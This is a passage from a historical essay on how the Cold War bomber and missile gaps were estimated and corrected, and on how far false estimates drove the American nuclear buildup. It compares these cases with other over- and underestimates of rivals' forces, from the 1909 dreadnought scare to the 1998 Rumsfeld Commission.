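The satellite programme, Corona, had begun in February 1958 and started badly. A test flight succeeded on 10 August 1960, and a week later the fourteenth mission carried a camera. It brought back 20 pounds of film, with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the first set gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

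Analysts could not rule out a large Soviet ICBM force until Corona satellites had photographed nearly all the places where launchers might be, which took until the summer of 1961. One after another, suspected sites turned out to be something else or still in early construction. Analysts also identified two real ICBM complexes in photographs taken that June and July, which gave them a pattern to look for.

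American analysts had meanwhile begun to doubt that the SS-6 was the missile they should be looking for. On 24 October 1960, a new Soviet ICBM exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The dead included the commander of the Soviet missile forces, whose death the Soviet government attributed to an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the test range, followed by three months without a launch, and slowly worked out what had happened. Tests in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union had a second-generation missile, the SS-7, which used fuel that could be stored in its tanks and needed far fewer support facilities. With the SS-7 on the way, the Soviet Union had a good reason not to build hundreds of SS-6s.

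By then the CIA also had a source in Moscow, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He had made contact in August 1960 and first met his American and British handlers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a tremendous ICBM programme, but that it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time.

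Penkovsky was right on both points, but his information did not settle the question. Three weeks later, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, 1961), the agencies still estimated 50–100 operational launchers, although they had not confirmed any outside the test range. They based this mainly on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and a judgment about how much they had probably missed. They now wrote that the lack of evidence could mean either that they were failing to see the launchers or that there were few to see, and that they could not be sure which was correct.

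In dissents to that estimate, Army and Navy intelligence thought there were no more than a few launchers, while the Air Force thought there were at least 120. The State Department's intelligence chief put the probable number at 75–125 and wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which he thought might be 200. His request would have brought back possible figures less than a year and a half after Gates had announced the change to probable ones.

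Kaplan told the JFK Library forum that senior officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no gap. The June estimate of 50–100 Soviet launchers suggests that they were less sure about Soviet numbers than he implies. They may still have stopped believing in a gap, because that many launchers was no longer an obvious lead over the American force.

### The September estimate

National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-8/1-61, dated 21 September 1961, ended the argument over the missile gap for everyone except the Air Force. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the agencies said that new information had caused "a sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength. They now put the force at 10–25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the coming months. They had good coverage of more than half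 of the area where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be.

Even this estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union had four operational SS-6 launchers, all at Plesetsk. Much of the error came from what each end of the range allowed for. The low figure allowed for a token force that included launchers at the Tyuratam test range, where there were at least four more, bringing the total close to ten. The high figure allowed for a few complete complexes that the satellites had missed, but there were none.

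The agencies' explanation for the small force has held up well. They judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and to speed up work on the next generation. They still believed that Moscow eventually wanted several hundred launchers, and their forecast for mid-1963 was 75–125, compared with an actual number of 91. Once they knew which missile the Soviet Union was deploying and how long a launch site took to build, they could forecast two years ahead with fair accuracy.

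The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He estimated that about 50 launchers had been operational in mid-1961, and expected 100 a year later and 250 in mid-1963. According to the fuller text in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he expected the Soviet Union to keep deploying the SS-6 until its successor was ready, because he thought it would not accept a long delay in building up its force. The argument was coherent, but Soviet leaders had accepted the delay. The photographs had still led even the most reluctant agency to cut its estimate by more than half, from at least 120 in June.

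The table compares the main forecasts with the numbers Parkinson and Potter give from later analysis. The numbers are for launchers, except in the first row, where they are for missiles.

| Estimate | Whose figure | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (missiles) | All agencies | 100–500 | up to 500 | 500 | – |
| February 1960 | Agreed range | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
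| February 1960 | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | – | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | – | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961 | Main text | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Main text | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
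| September 1961 | Air Force | – | about 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Actual launchers | | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The first row gives ranges because the starting date was uncertain, and its figure of 500 is the number of missiles the Soviet Union could have had, not the number the agencies thought likely. Almost every other forecast in the table was also too high, although British estimates were more accurate. The Army and Navy came closest among the American agencies. Kaplan reports that few people took their low numbers seriously, because both services competed with the Air Force for money and had reasons to play down Soviet missiles.

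The September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which could not reach the United States, at 250–300. These missiles had ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, and most of the launchers were in the western Soviet Union, within reach of NATO targets from Norway to Turkey. Satellite photographs had firmly identified about 50 sites there, with some 200 launch pads. The launcher estimate was essentially the same as in June, but the evidence for it was now better. The agencies had been roughly right about the number of missiles, though they had wrongly believed that the missiles moved about in mobile units.

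The Soviet Union had in fact carried out a large missile buildup, aimed mainly at Europe. American analysts had misjudged Soviet bombers in much the same way. The agencies now concluded that Soviet claims of greatly increased striking power rested mainly on the ability to hit Europe and other nearby regions. This could reassure Americans who worried only about a surprise attack on the United States, but not West Germans, whose country was within range.

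### Calling the bluff

On 25 September, four days after the date of the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap, reported in *The Washington Post* that the government had cut its maximum figure for Soviet ICBMs from about 200 to well under 50. The administration then had to decide how to tell Khrushchev that it knew he had been bluffing. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to him, but Naftali found no sign that anyone proposed using it. Instead, the deputy secretary of defense made a speech announcing that the United States was ahead.

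Naftali sees the Cuban missile crisis as a result of the speech. Khrushchev now knew that the Americans understood how weak he was, but he still thought he had to frighten them to deter them. According to Soviet records that Naftali used, Khrushchev responded by deciding to increase the pressure around the world in 1962. He had other motives for sending missiles to Cuba, including defending its new government, so the speech can be only part of the explanation. But the missiles were medium-range ones, which the Soviet Union had in quantity, and they could reach the United States from Cuba.

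## Did the false gaps cause the American buildups?

The order of events supports only part of the usual account, in which the United States thought it was behind, armed to catch up and ended up far ahead. The government ordered many of the weapons before the alarm began, and others after senior officials had stopped believing in a gap.

### Bombers

The bomber gap had one clear effect on the budget. In the summer of 1956, after the Symington hearings, Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than the administration had requested, much of it for B-52s. This was a modest addition to a very large force. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, a planning paper from September 1961, listed 555 B-52s and 1,125 B-47s in service in mid-1961.

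The bomber gap explains almost none of the B-47 fleet. The B-47 was a medium bomber that depended on overseas bases or refuelling in flight. The Air Force ordered most of its B-47s during the Korean War, and the last one left the factory in 1957, when American intelligence was still forecasting at least 400 Soviet heavy bombers.

B-52 production continued for several years after the alarm. The United States had about 400 B-52s in early 1960 and planned to have 630 by mid-1962, although in 1958 the agencies had cut their forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers to 100–200. Some of the later aircraft came from orders placed during the alarm. But the Air Force was still asking for another wing of 45 in 1961, long after the bomber gap had vanished. McNamara refused because the country already had plenty of bombers, missiles were better against most targets, and the same money would buy 250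 Minuteman missiles or six Polaris submarines.

The United States had decided to rely on nuclear weapons before the Moscow air display of 1955, in large part because of cost. In a television interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that the NATO allies set a goal in 1952 of 92 divisions to face an estimated 175 on the Soviet side. They were unwilling to pay for that many, so in 1954 they cut the goal to 30 and planned to make up the difference with nuclear weapons. The Naval History and Heritage Command also stresses the Eisenhower administration's wish to avoid another costly land war like Korea.

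McNamara added that the West had consistently overestimated Soviet conventional forces. If he was right, the false gap that contributed to the American bomber buildup was in army divisions.

### Missiles after Sputnik

By October 1957 the United States was already developing the Atlas and Titan ICBMs, the shorter-range Thor and Jupiter, and Polaris. In January 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defence spending for that year, mostly for missiles, early warning and the dispersal of bombers to more bases. The Gaither committee had recommended far more, roughly $44 billion over five years, including a large programme of fallout shelters, which he would not fund.

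Eisenhower's administration also limited some of the missile programs it had sped up. In early 1959, Time reported that Jupiter would stop at three squadrons of about 15 missiles each and Thor at five squadrons, and that production of both would end before the end of 1960 unless the NATO allies showed more interest. In the same months, Defense Secretary McElroy was warning Congress of a large Soviet lead, but the administration did not try to match the Soviet numbers in the alarming forecasts it was publishing.

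The reaction to Sputnik was also partly a response to a real danger. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM, and American bombers were crowded onto unprotected airfields. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls part of what followed a necessary and overdue adjustment.

### The decisions of 1961

Kennedy ordered faster work on Polaris on 30 January 1961, ten days after taking office, and again on 28 March, according to Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*. The March programme also doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

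Between those dates, McNamara concluded that there was a missile gap but that it favoured the United States, the reverse of what Kennedy had claimed. He and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had spent their first three or four weeks in office looking for it. McNamara told a group of reporters what he had found, in a session he thought was off the record. Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun. Kennedy's press secretary called the finding "absolutely wrong", and the next day Kennedy called it only "premature". The journalist I. F. Stone, reviewing McNamara's book *The Essence of Security* for The New York Review of Books, points out that six weeks later Kennedy was still telling Congress that the country had not led the world in missile strength.

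Kennedy may sincerely have believed in the gap when he gave the January order. It is harder to believe that he still did by the time of the March programme, although McNamara probably remembered the evidence against it as more certain than it was. In June, the agencies still thought the Soviet Union had 50–100 ICBM launchers.

The larger plan came in McNamara's September paper, which reached the White House shortly after the 23rd. The new intelligence estimate of 21 September gave the Soviet Union 10–25 launchers. McNamara's paper gave it 25–50, so he had probably taken his figures from earlier work. Even with these higher figures, he planned for an American lead in mid-1964, with about 850 ICBMs against the 200–400 he expected the Soviet Union to have.

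The table compares his plan with what the Air Force and Navy wanted. The last column comes from a speech given six years later, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967).

| | In service, mid-1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967 | Air Force and Navy proposals for mid-1967 | In service, September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 and B-58 bombers | 595 | 710 | 755 | about 600 |
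| Minuteman missiles | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Polaris missiles | 80 | 656 | 720 | 656 |

In the week the missile gap officially ended, McNamara proposed exactly the numbers of Minuteman and Polaris missiles that the United States ended up with. His plan put 100 of the 1,000 Minutemen on mobile launchers, but all of them went into underground silos.

### Why 1,000 Minutemen?

McNamara's paper justified the force by what it could destroy after a Soviet surprise attack. His planners listed 1,350–2,200 targets in the Soviet Union for 1967. Only 200 of these were cities and industry, while 450–1,300 were sites for ICBMs that the Soviet Union might have by then. High forecasts of Soviet missiles could therefore increase American orders in a second way, because each extra launch site was another target and so a reason for more American missiles, even if the United States was well ahead.

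The calculations also showed that the extra weapons would add little to deterrence. In the middle case for 1967, McNamara's force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, and so would the force that the Air Force and Navy wanted, which had 1,682 more ICBMs and Polaris missiles. The larger force would do better mainly against military targets. It would destroy 25 per cent of hardened ICBM sites, compared with 7 per cent for McNamara's force.

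Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, used the same kind of reasoning to argue for a smaller force. They thought McNamara's numbers were at least double what was needed. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said their alternative was 500 or 600 land-based missiles and half to two-thirds of the proposed submarines. He argued that fewer weapons would be enough to deter an attack, and that the lower estimates of Soviet forces meant fewer military targets. McNamara's analysts wanted to buy missiles until adding more would do little further damage, a point they called "the flat of the curve". Kaysen replied that the curve never becomes completely flat, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

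Wiesner remembered the argument in front of Kennedy over the number of missiles as mostly political. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he said he first wanted to keep what he recalled as Eisenhower's limit of 200, then agreed with Kaysen on 400. McNamara wanted 1,000. By Wiesner's account, McNamara said that after all the missile-gap talk they could not ask Congress for fewer "and not get murdered", and Kennedy accepted this.

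The Air Force was asking for many more missiles. McNamara recalled that the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted 10,000 Minutemen and that the Air Force chief of staff had cut the request to 3,000. During a visit to Vandenberg Air Force Base in 1962, the SAC commander started to tell Kennedy, "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". Kennedy interrupted him to check with McNamara, who said they were ordering 1,000. Kaysen thought the Air Force would come up with enough targets to justify any number of missiles it could get approved.

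Other White House memoirs mention a further bargain. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide whom Stone quotes, thought McNamara could not cut the missile request further because he was already fighting the Air Force and its allies in Congress over the B-70 bomber. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a detailed history of the missile programme, also attributes the figure of 1,000 to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress rather than to a calculation of what deterrence required.

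McNamara gave a different explanation in the WGBH interview. He said that missiles took five to seven years to go from order to deployment, so he had to plan for the force the Soviet Union might have by then. He based the 1,000 on what he called the "most probable worst case", and suspected that Kaysen had used the most probable case. His 1961 paper partly supports this, because the 850 American ICBMs planned for mid-1964 equalled the highest forecast of the Soviet force, which came from the Air Force.

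But the same paper weakens the argument about delay. McNamara wrote that he was expanding Minuteman production to more than 60 a month, and that a new missile would then take about 26 months from order to deployment. He was confident that he would discover a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. If he was right, the extra factory capacity already protected against surprise, and he had less need to buy the missiles in advance.

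The participants were speaking about 25 years later, and they disagree on details such as whether the smaller figure was 400 or closer to 600. Wiesner and Kaysen had also lost the argument, which may have made them more inclined to attribute the result to politics. Still, Kaysen said that he and McNamara's analysts had a genuine intellectual discussion rather than a political fight, although he thought politics had influenced the final decision. The analysis could justify a wide range of numbers, and politics influenced which one Kennedy chose.

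### What McNamara and Johnson said in 1967

The best-known evidence that false beliefs caused the buildup is a passage from McNamara's speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that with more accurate information, the United States "simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". Shortened versions of the speech omit the passage, but McNamara reprinted it in his book, and Stone quotes it at length.

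In this line, McNamara was talking about information on *planned* Soviet forces. In the same passage he said the Soviet Union had only a very small operational arsenal in 1961, but had the industry to enlarge it greatly. By his account, the United States was insuring itself against a future buildup and already knew that the present gap was false. Writers who use the line to show that the missile gap caused the buildup often leave out this context.

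Stone thought even this explanation was an excuse. He argued that Kennedy and McNamara knew they were ahead and overbuilt to satisfy the armed services and the aircraft industry. The explanation was also useful to McNamara in 1967. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that he announced a light defence against Chinese missiles while warning that a heavy one would drive the Soviet Union to build more offensive weapons. The 1961 decision gave him an example of one side's precautions provoking the other, and blaming it on poor information was more comfortable than blaming it on fear of Congress.

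President Johnson had made a broader claim that March, in remarks in Nashville that he did not intend for publication. He said that satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the enemy had, that American guesses had been far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need. Johnson was defending the cost of the space programme and did not say which weapons he meant. The remark is good evidence that he thought the overestimates had been expensive, but it does not show which decisions they had changed.

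### The Soviet response

In December 1960, before Kennedy took office, Wiesner and Walt Rostow, another future Kennedy adviser, met Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet foreign ministry in Moscow. According to Schlesinger, Kuznetsov brought up the missile gap and warned that if the new administration rearmed on a massive scale, it could not expect the Russians to sit still. Rostow answered that any American increase would make deterrence more stable, but Kuznetsov dismissed this.

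Wiesner later thought that the Soviet Union had good reason to fear the buildup, and that this might have contributed to its decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961. He admitted that this was conjecture. He was also unsure why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year. He suggested that Khrushchev might have wanted to defend Cuba, or might have seen a few medium-range missiles there as a surer way to retaliate than Soviet ICBMs, which were easy to destroy and took hours to prepare.

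McNamara thought Soviet weakness was dangerous. He recalled that the United States had about 20 strategic warheads for every Soviet one, and that the Soviet missiles stood unprotected in the open. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have fired first because they expected to lose everything if they waited. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told McNamara that the Soviet Union was starting to protect its missile sites, he replied "thank God". A Republican senator demanded his resignation over the remark.

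The first part of the Soviet ICBM buildup cannot have been a reaction to Kennedy's programme. Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to rely on strategic missiles, and the Soviet Union was testing the SS-7 and building sites before McNamara wrote his September paper. American decisions could have influenced the larger expansion of the mid-1960s. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara raised his forecast for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 Soviet launchers to 600–700 and attributed the whole increase to a new missile, the SS-11. The Soviet Union passed 1,000 ICBMs around the end of the decade.

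Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet buildup was a reaction to the American one. At the JFK Library forum, Kaplan said that the American force may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, but that others believe the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway. Naftali traced part of the problem to Khrushchev's earlier bluffing, which encouraged the Americans to shift the balance further against him. McNamara said in 1967 that the Soviet buildup was "in part" a reaction. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim, because the humiliation in Cuba and the change of Soviet leaders in 1964 came between the American decisions and the largest Soviet increases.

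### What correct estimates would have changed

The bomber gap had a small effect. If the agencies had forecast 150 Soviet heavy bombers in 1956, Congress would have had much less reason to vote the extra money, and the last few B-52 wings might have arrived later or not at all. The United States would still have had well over 1,000 bombers, most of them B-47s it had already bought.

After Sputnik, the false forecasts had a moderate effect on the American buildup, mostly on its timing. If the American government had known that the Soviet Union would have only four ICBM launchers in 1961, it could have taken longer over Atlas and might not have sent Thor and Jupiter missiles to Europe. It would probably still have built Polaris and Minuteman. McNamara preferred missiles because they were fast and no defence could stop them, and both reasons would have held against a much smaller Soviet force.

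The missile gap had its largest effect on the size of the force that Kennedy ordered in 1961, and that effect was mostly indirect. McNamara no longer believed in the gap, but Congress had heard about it for years and Kennedy had campaigned on it. Without that history, Kennedy might have accepted close to the 400–600 Minutemen that Wiesner and Kaysen wanted, so the gap could account for up to 600 of the final 1,000. The true number is probably lower, because the Air Force would have asked for thousands of missiles anyway.

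Correct information about Soviet plans might not have reduced the American force as much as McNamara claimed in 1967. If he had known in 1961 that the Soviet Union would have more than 1,000 ICBMs within a decade, Congress and the Air Force would have had a better argument for matching them. A smaller American force might have led Soviet leaders to build fewer ICBMs, but McNamara could not have been sure of that.

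## How often have states overestimated rivals, and how often underestimated them?

The bomber and missile gaps involved one country and one rival over less than a decade, so they cannot show whether states usually overestimate their rivals. Other twentieth-century cases include serious errors in both directions, and sometimes an overestimate came soon after an underestimate.

### Dreadnoughts, air raids and the German atomic bomb

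In early 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the new battleships that had made all earlier ones obsolete. The arms maker Krupp had enlarged its capacity to produce guns and armour, and Germany had promised contracts for two ships before its parliament approved the money. Ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and the leader of the opposition thought 21 or more was possible. Germany had nine by then, including battlecruisers. The British cabinet, which had initially argued over whether to build four or six new ships, ordered eight.

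Winston Churchill, who had argued for building only four ships, later wrote that he had been right about the German numbers but wrong about the larger danger. Britain was at war with Germany by 1914 and needed the extra ships. It is hard to judge the harm done by a false estimate when it leads a government to buy something useful.

British estimates of the German air force in the 1930s were wrong in both directions. Until about 1935 the Air Ministry expected it to grow more slowly than it did. Hitler then falsely told British ministers that he had as many aircraft as Britain, and for the rest of the decade Britain overestimated the threat. In 1937 officials were planning for an air offensive that might kill 600,000 people in 60 days. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. The planners' main mistake was assuming far too many deaths per ton of bombs,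 which a perfect count of German aircraft would not have corrected. Fear of bombing contributed to British caution during the Munich crisis of 1938, but it also helped secure funding for the radar and fighters that Britain relied on in 1940.

Fear of a German atomic bomb had the largest consequences of the three. Most of the scientists who pressed the United States to build a bomb did so because they thought Germany was building one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments minister and physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The American project, which absorbed 0.4 per cent of the country's output in 1944, continued after Allied investigators found late that year that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The overestimate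 was an honest error rather than threat inflation. Even the *Bulletin* article, which warns against mistaken races, accepts that the scientists were right to urge the project given what they knew in 1942.

### Pearl Harbor and the first Soviet bomb

In February 1941 the head of the US Navy advised the commander at Pearl Harbor that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully. The harbour was about 40 feet deep. The Navy qualified this advice in June, but the fleet still had no nets around its battleships in December, when 40 Japanese aircraft attacked them with torpedoes adapted for shallow water. Three days later, Japanese naval aircraft sank two large British warships several hundred miles from their own bases. Japan had hidden its torpedo work, but foreign observers could see the general quality of its naval aviation. Western officers had received reports from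 China of the new Japanese fighter, the Zero, for more than a year, and many had not believed them.

In July 1949, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast on 20 September, even though American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion. The shock of the test helped persuade President Truman to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Underestimates can therefore also cause buildups once they are discovered.

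### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By the early 1970s, many critics of American defence policy thought the government habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then built up its own in response. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and found 51 that he could compare with what the Soviet Union later deployed.

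The Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of the 51 cases, and the top of the range in 42. On average, the middle of the range was 67 per cent of the true number for ICBMs, 74 per cent for submarine missiles, 77 per cent for medium bombers and 91 per cent for heavy bombers. These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because each total included launchers that the Soviet Union had already built or started. Excluding those, Wohlstetter found that the Soviet Union had added about three times as many new ICBMs as the secretaries expected, and twice as many submarine missiles.

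The worst of these errors were about the Soviet ICBM buildup. In April 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union was seeking a strategic force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs at the time. The number rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967, and passed 1,200 in 1970. An internal CIA review from 1989, which Garthoff reprints, also found that the estimates of the mid-1960s did not foresee this growth.

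Wohlstetter's count refutes the claim that American forecasts were always too high. It is much weaker evidence for the opposite tendency, because the 51 forecasts cover overlapping years of one buildup by one country and so are far from independent. The series also starts just after the missile gap ended. Almost half of the forecasts concern bombers, and these were wrong because they assumed the Soviet Union would scrap old aircraft sooner than it did. One early ICBM forecast was also quite accurate. In February 1962, McNamara gave a range of 350–650 for mid-1967, and the true figure was about 570.

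Wohlstetter also doubted that a high estimate necessarily produces a buildup. McNamara had rejected a heavy missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet missile force to be too large for it. In the 1950s, by contrast, planners had spent heavily on air defences partly because they underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have ICBMs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived this part of his argument against critics who say that American weapons programmes set off Soviet or Russian ones.

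### The replies to Wohlstetter

*Foreign Policy* printed three replies alongside Wohlstetter's (1974) second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control, objected that no serious analyst believed in "invariable" overestimation. They also pointed out that Wohlstetter had counted launchers and ignored what the missiles could do. In 1970 the defense secretary warned that the Soviet Union might have its first missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) by mid-1971, but it was still testing them in 1974. McNamara said in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile that year, but by Halperin and Stone's account it did not test one until 1973.

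Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was sympathetic to Wohlstetter, added the largest overestimate. He recalled that in the early 1960s the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range interceptors against ballistic missiles. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The forecast was one reason the United States put MIRVs on its missiles, so that enough warheads would get through.

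Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended the alarm even though it had been false. In late 1960, he wrote, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap, so doing nothing meant taking a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. He wrongly treated the share of analysts who feared a gap as the probability that one existed, and wrongly assumed that a Soviet lead in missiles would have made an attack certain.

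Halperin and Stone's objection about quality limits Wohlstetter's finding to numbers of launchers and aircraft, but it does not support the theory of constant exaggeration. An internal review of February 1976, also in Garthoff's collection, found the same mixture of overestimates and underestimates in assessments of the threat to American missile silos. The agencies had expected accurate Soviet missiles too soon but had underestimated the number of warheads and the carrying capacity.

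### Team B and the window of vulnerability

Wohlstetter's articles helped prompt the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, to let panels of outside experts examine the secret evidence on Soviet forces in 1976 and write their own assessments. The name Team B often refers only to the panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. That panel concluded that the agencies had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, and that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Another panel argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought.

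Their concern became known as the "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when the Soviet Union could supposedly destroy nearly all American land-based missiles in a first strike. The missiles sat in hardened silos, so a warhead had to land very close to destroy one. Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American figures for Soviet missile accuracy with test results in the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev. The usual measure of accuracy is the distance from the target within which half the warheads fall, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

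The agencies estimated the accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs at about 470 metres, and after Team B they generally used about 400. The true figure was 650–700. For the improved models of the late 1970s, they estimated 220–280 metres, but the Soviet military's own figure was 350–400. The Soviet Union did not deploy a missile accurate to 220 metres until 1988. In 1981 the agencies believed that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of American silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991.

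Some forecasts of weapon numbers were also too high. One projection allowed for as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The missile types and numbers that Podvig lists for 1985 add up to between 6,000 and 6,500 warheads. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235.

The panel was still right that the agencies had missed something. The February 1976 review, written before Team B started work, had already admitted that the estimates of the 1960s failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build large forces. But when Team B corrected for that error, the agencies had already begun to make the opposite one. According to the 1989 review, every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones.

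The evidence on Soviet aims is less conclusive than the evidence on accuracy. Former Soviet officers said after the Cold War that they had not sought a first-strike force, although they had reasons to describe their plans as defensive. Podvig partly supports their accounts by showing that Soviet leaders decided around 1970 to put new missiles in hardened silos, so that the missiles could survive an attack for use in retaliation. The interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* also describe a Soviet misreading. The Soviet high command saw from satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected, and concluded that their missiles were meant for a first strike.

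The supposed window helped to justify the MX and Trident II missiles and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan. The United States would probably have built some new weapons anyway, because the Soviet Union really had deployed more than 3,000 ICBM warheads by the end of the 1970s.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995, American intelligence agencies forecast that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Members of Congress thought this forecast was complacent and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. In July 1998, the commission warned that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the United States might not learn of that decision for several years.

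Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association leaves out the original forecast's condition and says that several states could deploy ICBMs within five years. The original was more careful but almost impossible to refute, because nobody could say when the five years had started. The forecast looked prescient six weeks later, when North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. That year's intelligence estimate emphasized the possibility that Iran would test an ICBM between about 2005 and 2010. Iran did not, and North Korea flew its first in 2017, so the unpopular forecast of 1995 had been correct.

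| Case | Forecast or belief | What was true | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts, 1909 | 17 or more by spring 1912 | 9 | Britain ordered eight ships |
| German bombing, 1937 | 600,000 dead in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war | Caution at Munich; money for air defence |
| German atomic bomb | A German bomb before an Allied one | No crash programme after June 1942 | Manhattan Project |
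| Japanese torpedo attack, 1941 | Needed 75 feet of water | Worked in about 40 | Unprotected battleships at Pearl Harbor |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Helped bring about the hydrogen bomb decision |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1962–72 | On average, two-thirds of the true number | Over 1,200 in 1970 | Distrust of later estimates |
| Soviet missile defence, early 1960s | 8,000–10,000 interceptors | Fewer than 100 by 1974 | MIRVs on American missiles |
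| Window of vulnerability | 75–80 per cent of US silos at risk in 1981 | Barely reached in 1991 | Helped justify MX and Trident II |
| New missile states, 1998 | ICBM within five years of a decision | First North Korean flight in 2017 | Missile defence law of 1999 |

### Why famous cases give a poor sample

Six of the nine cases in the table are overestimates, but that proportion is very weak evidence of how often states overestimate rivals, because these are cases that people had reasons to remember. Few people write books about estimates that were roughly right, while a false alarm that leads to a large programme leaves budgets, speeches and often a catchy name, and a bad underestimate may end in a disaster and an official inquiry.

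Judging forecasts by the famous cases can make them look biased when they are not. Suppose that agencies make 100 forecasts, of which 60 are about right, 20 are too high and 20 are too low. If half of the high ones cause a public alarm and a quarter of the low ones end in a disaster, historians will have ten famous overestimates, five famous underestimates and no famous successes.

Secrecy also affects the sample. Halperin and Stone complained that the government had declassified the launcher forecasts that supported Wohlstetter, but not the parts of the same documents on the quality of Soviet weapons.

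Some forecasts are also hard to score even when all the documents are available. Nitze believed that the Soviet Union gave up a large missile defence because American MIRVs would have overwhelmed it. If he was right, the agencies' forecast of thousands of interceptors may have been reasonable when they made it, and proved wrong partly because the United States acted on it. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article for the CIA, Abbot Smith admitted that when audiences asked him how accurate the agencies had been, his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing".

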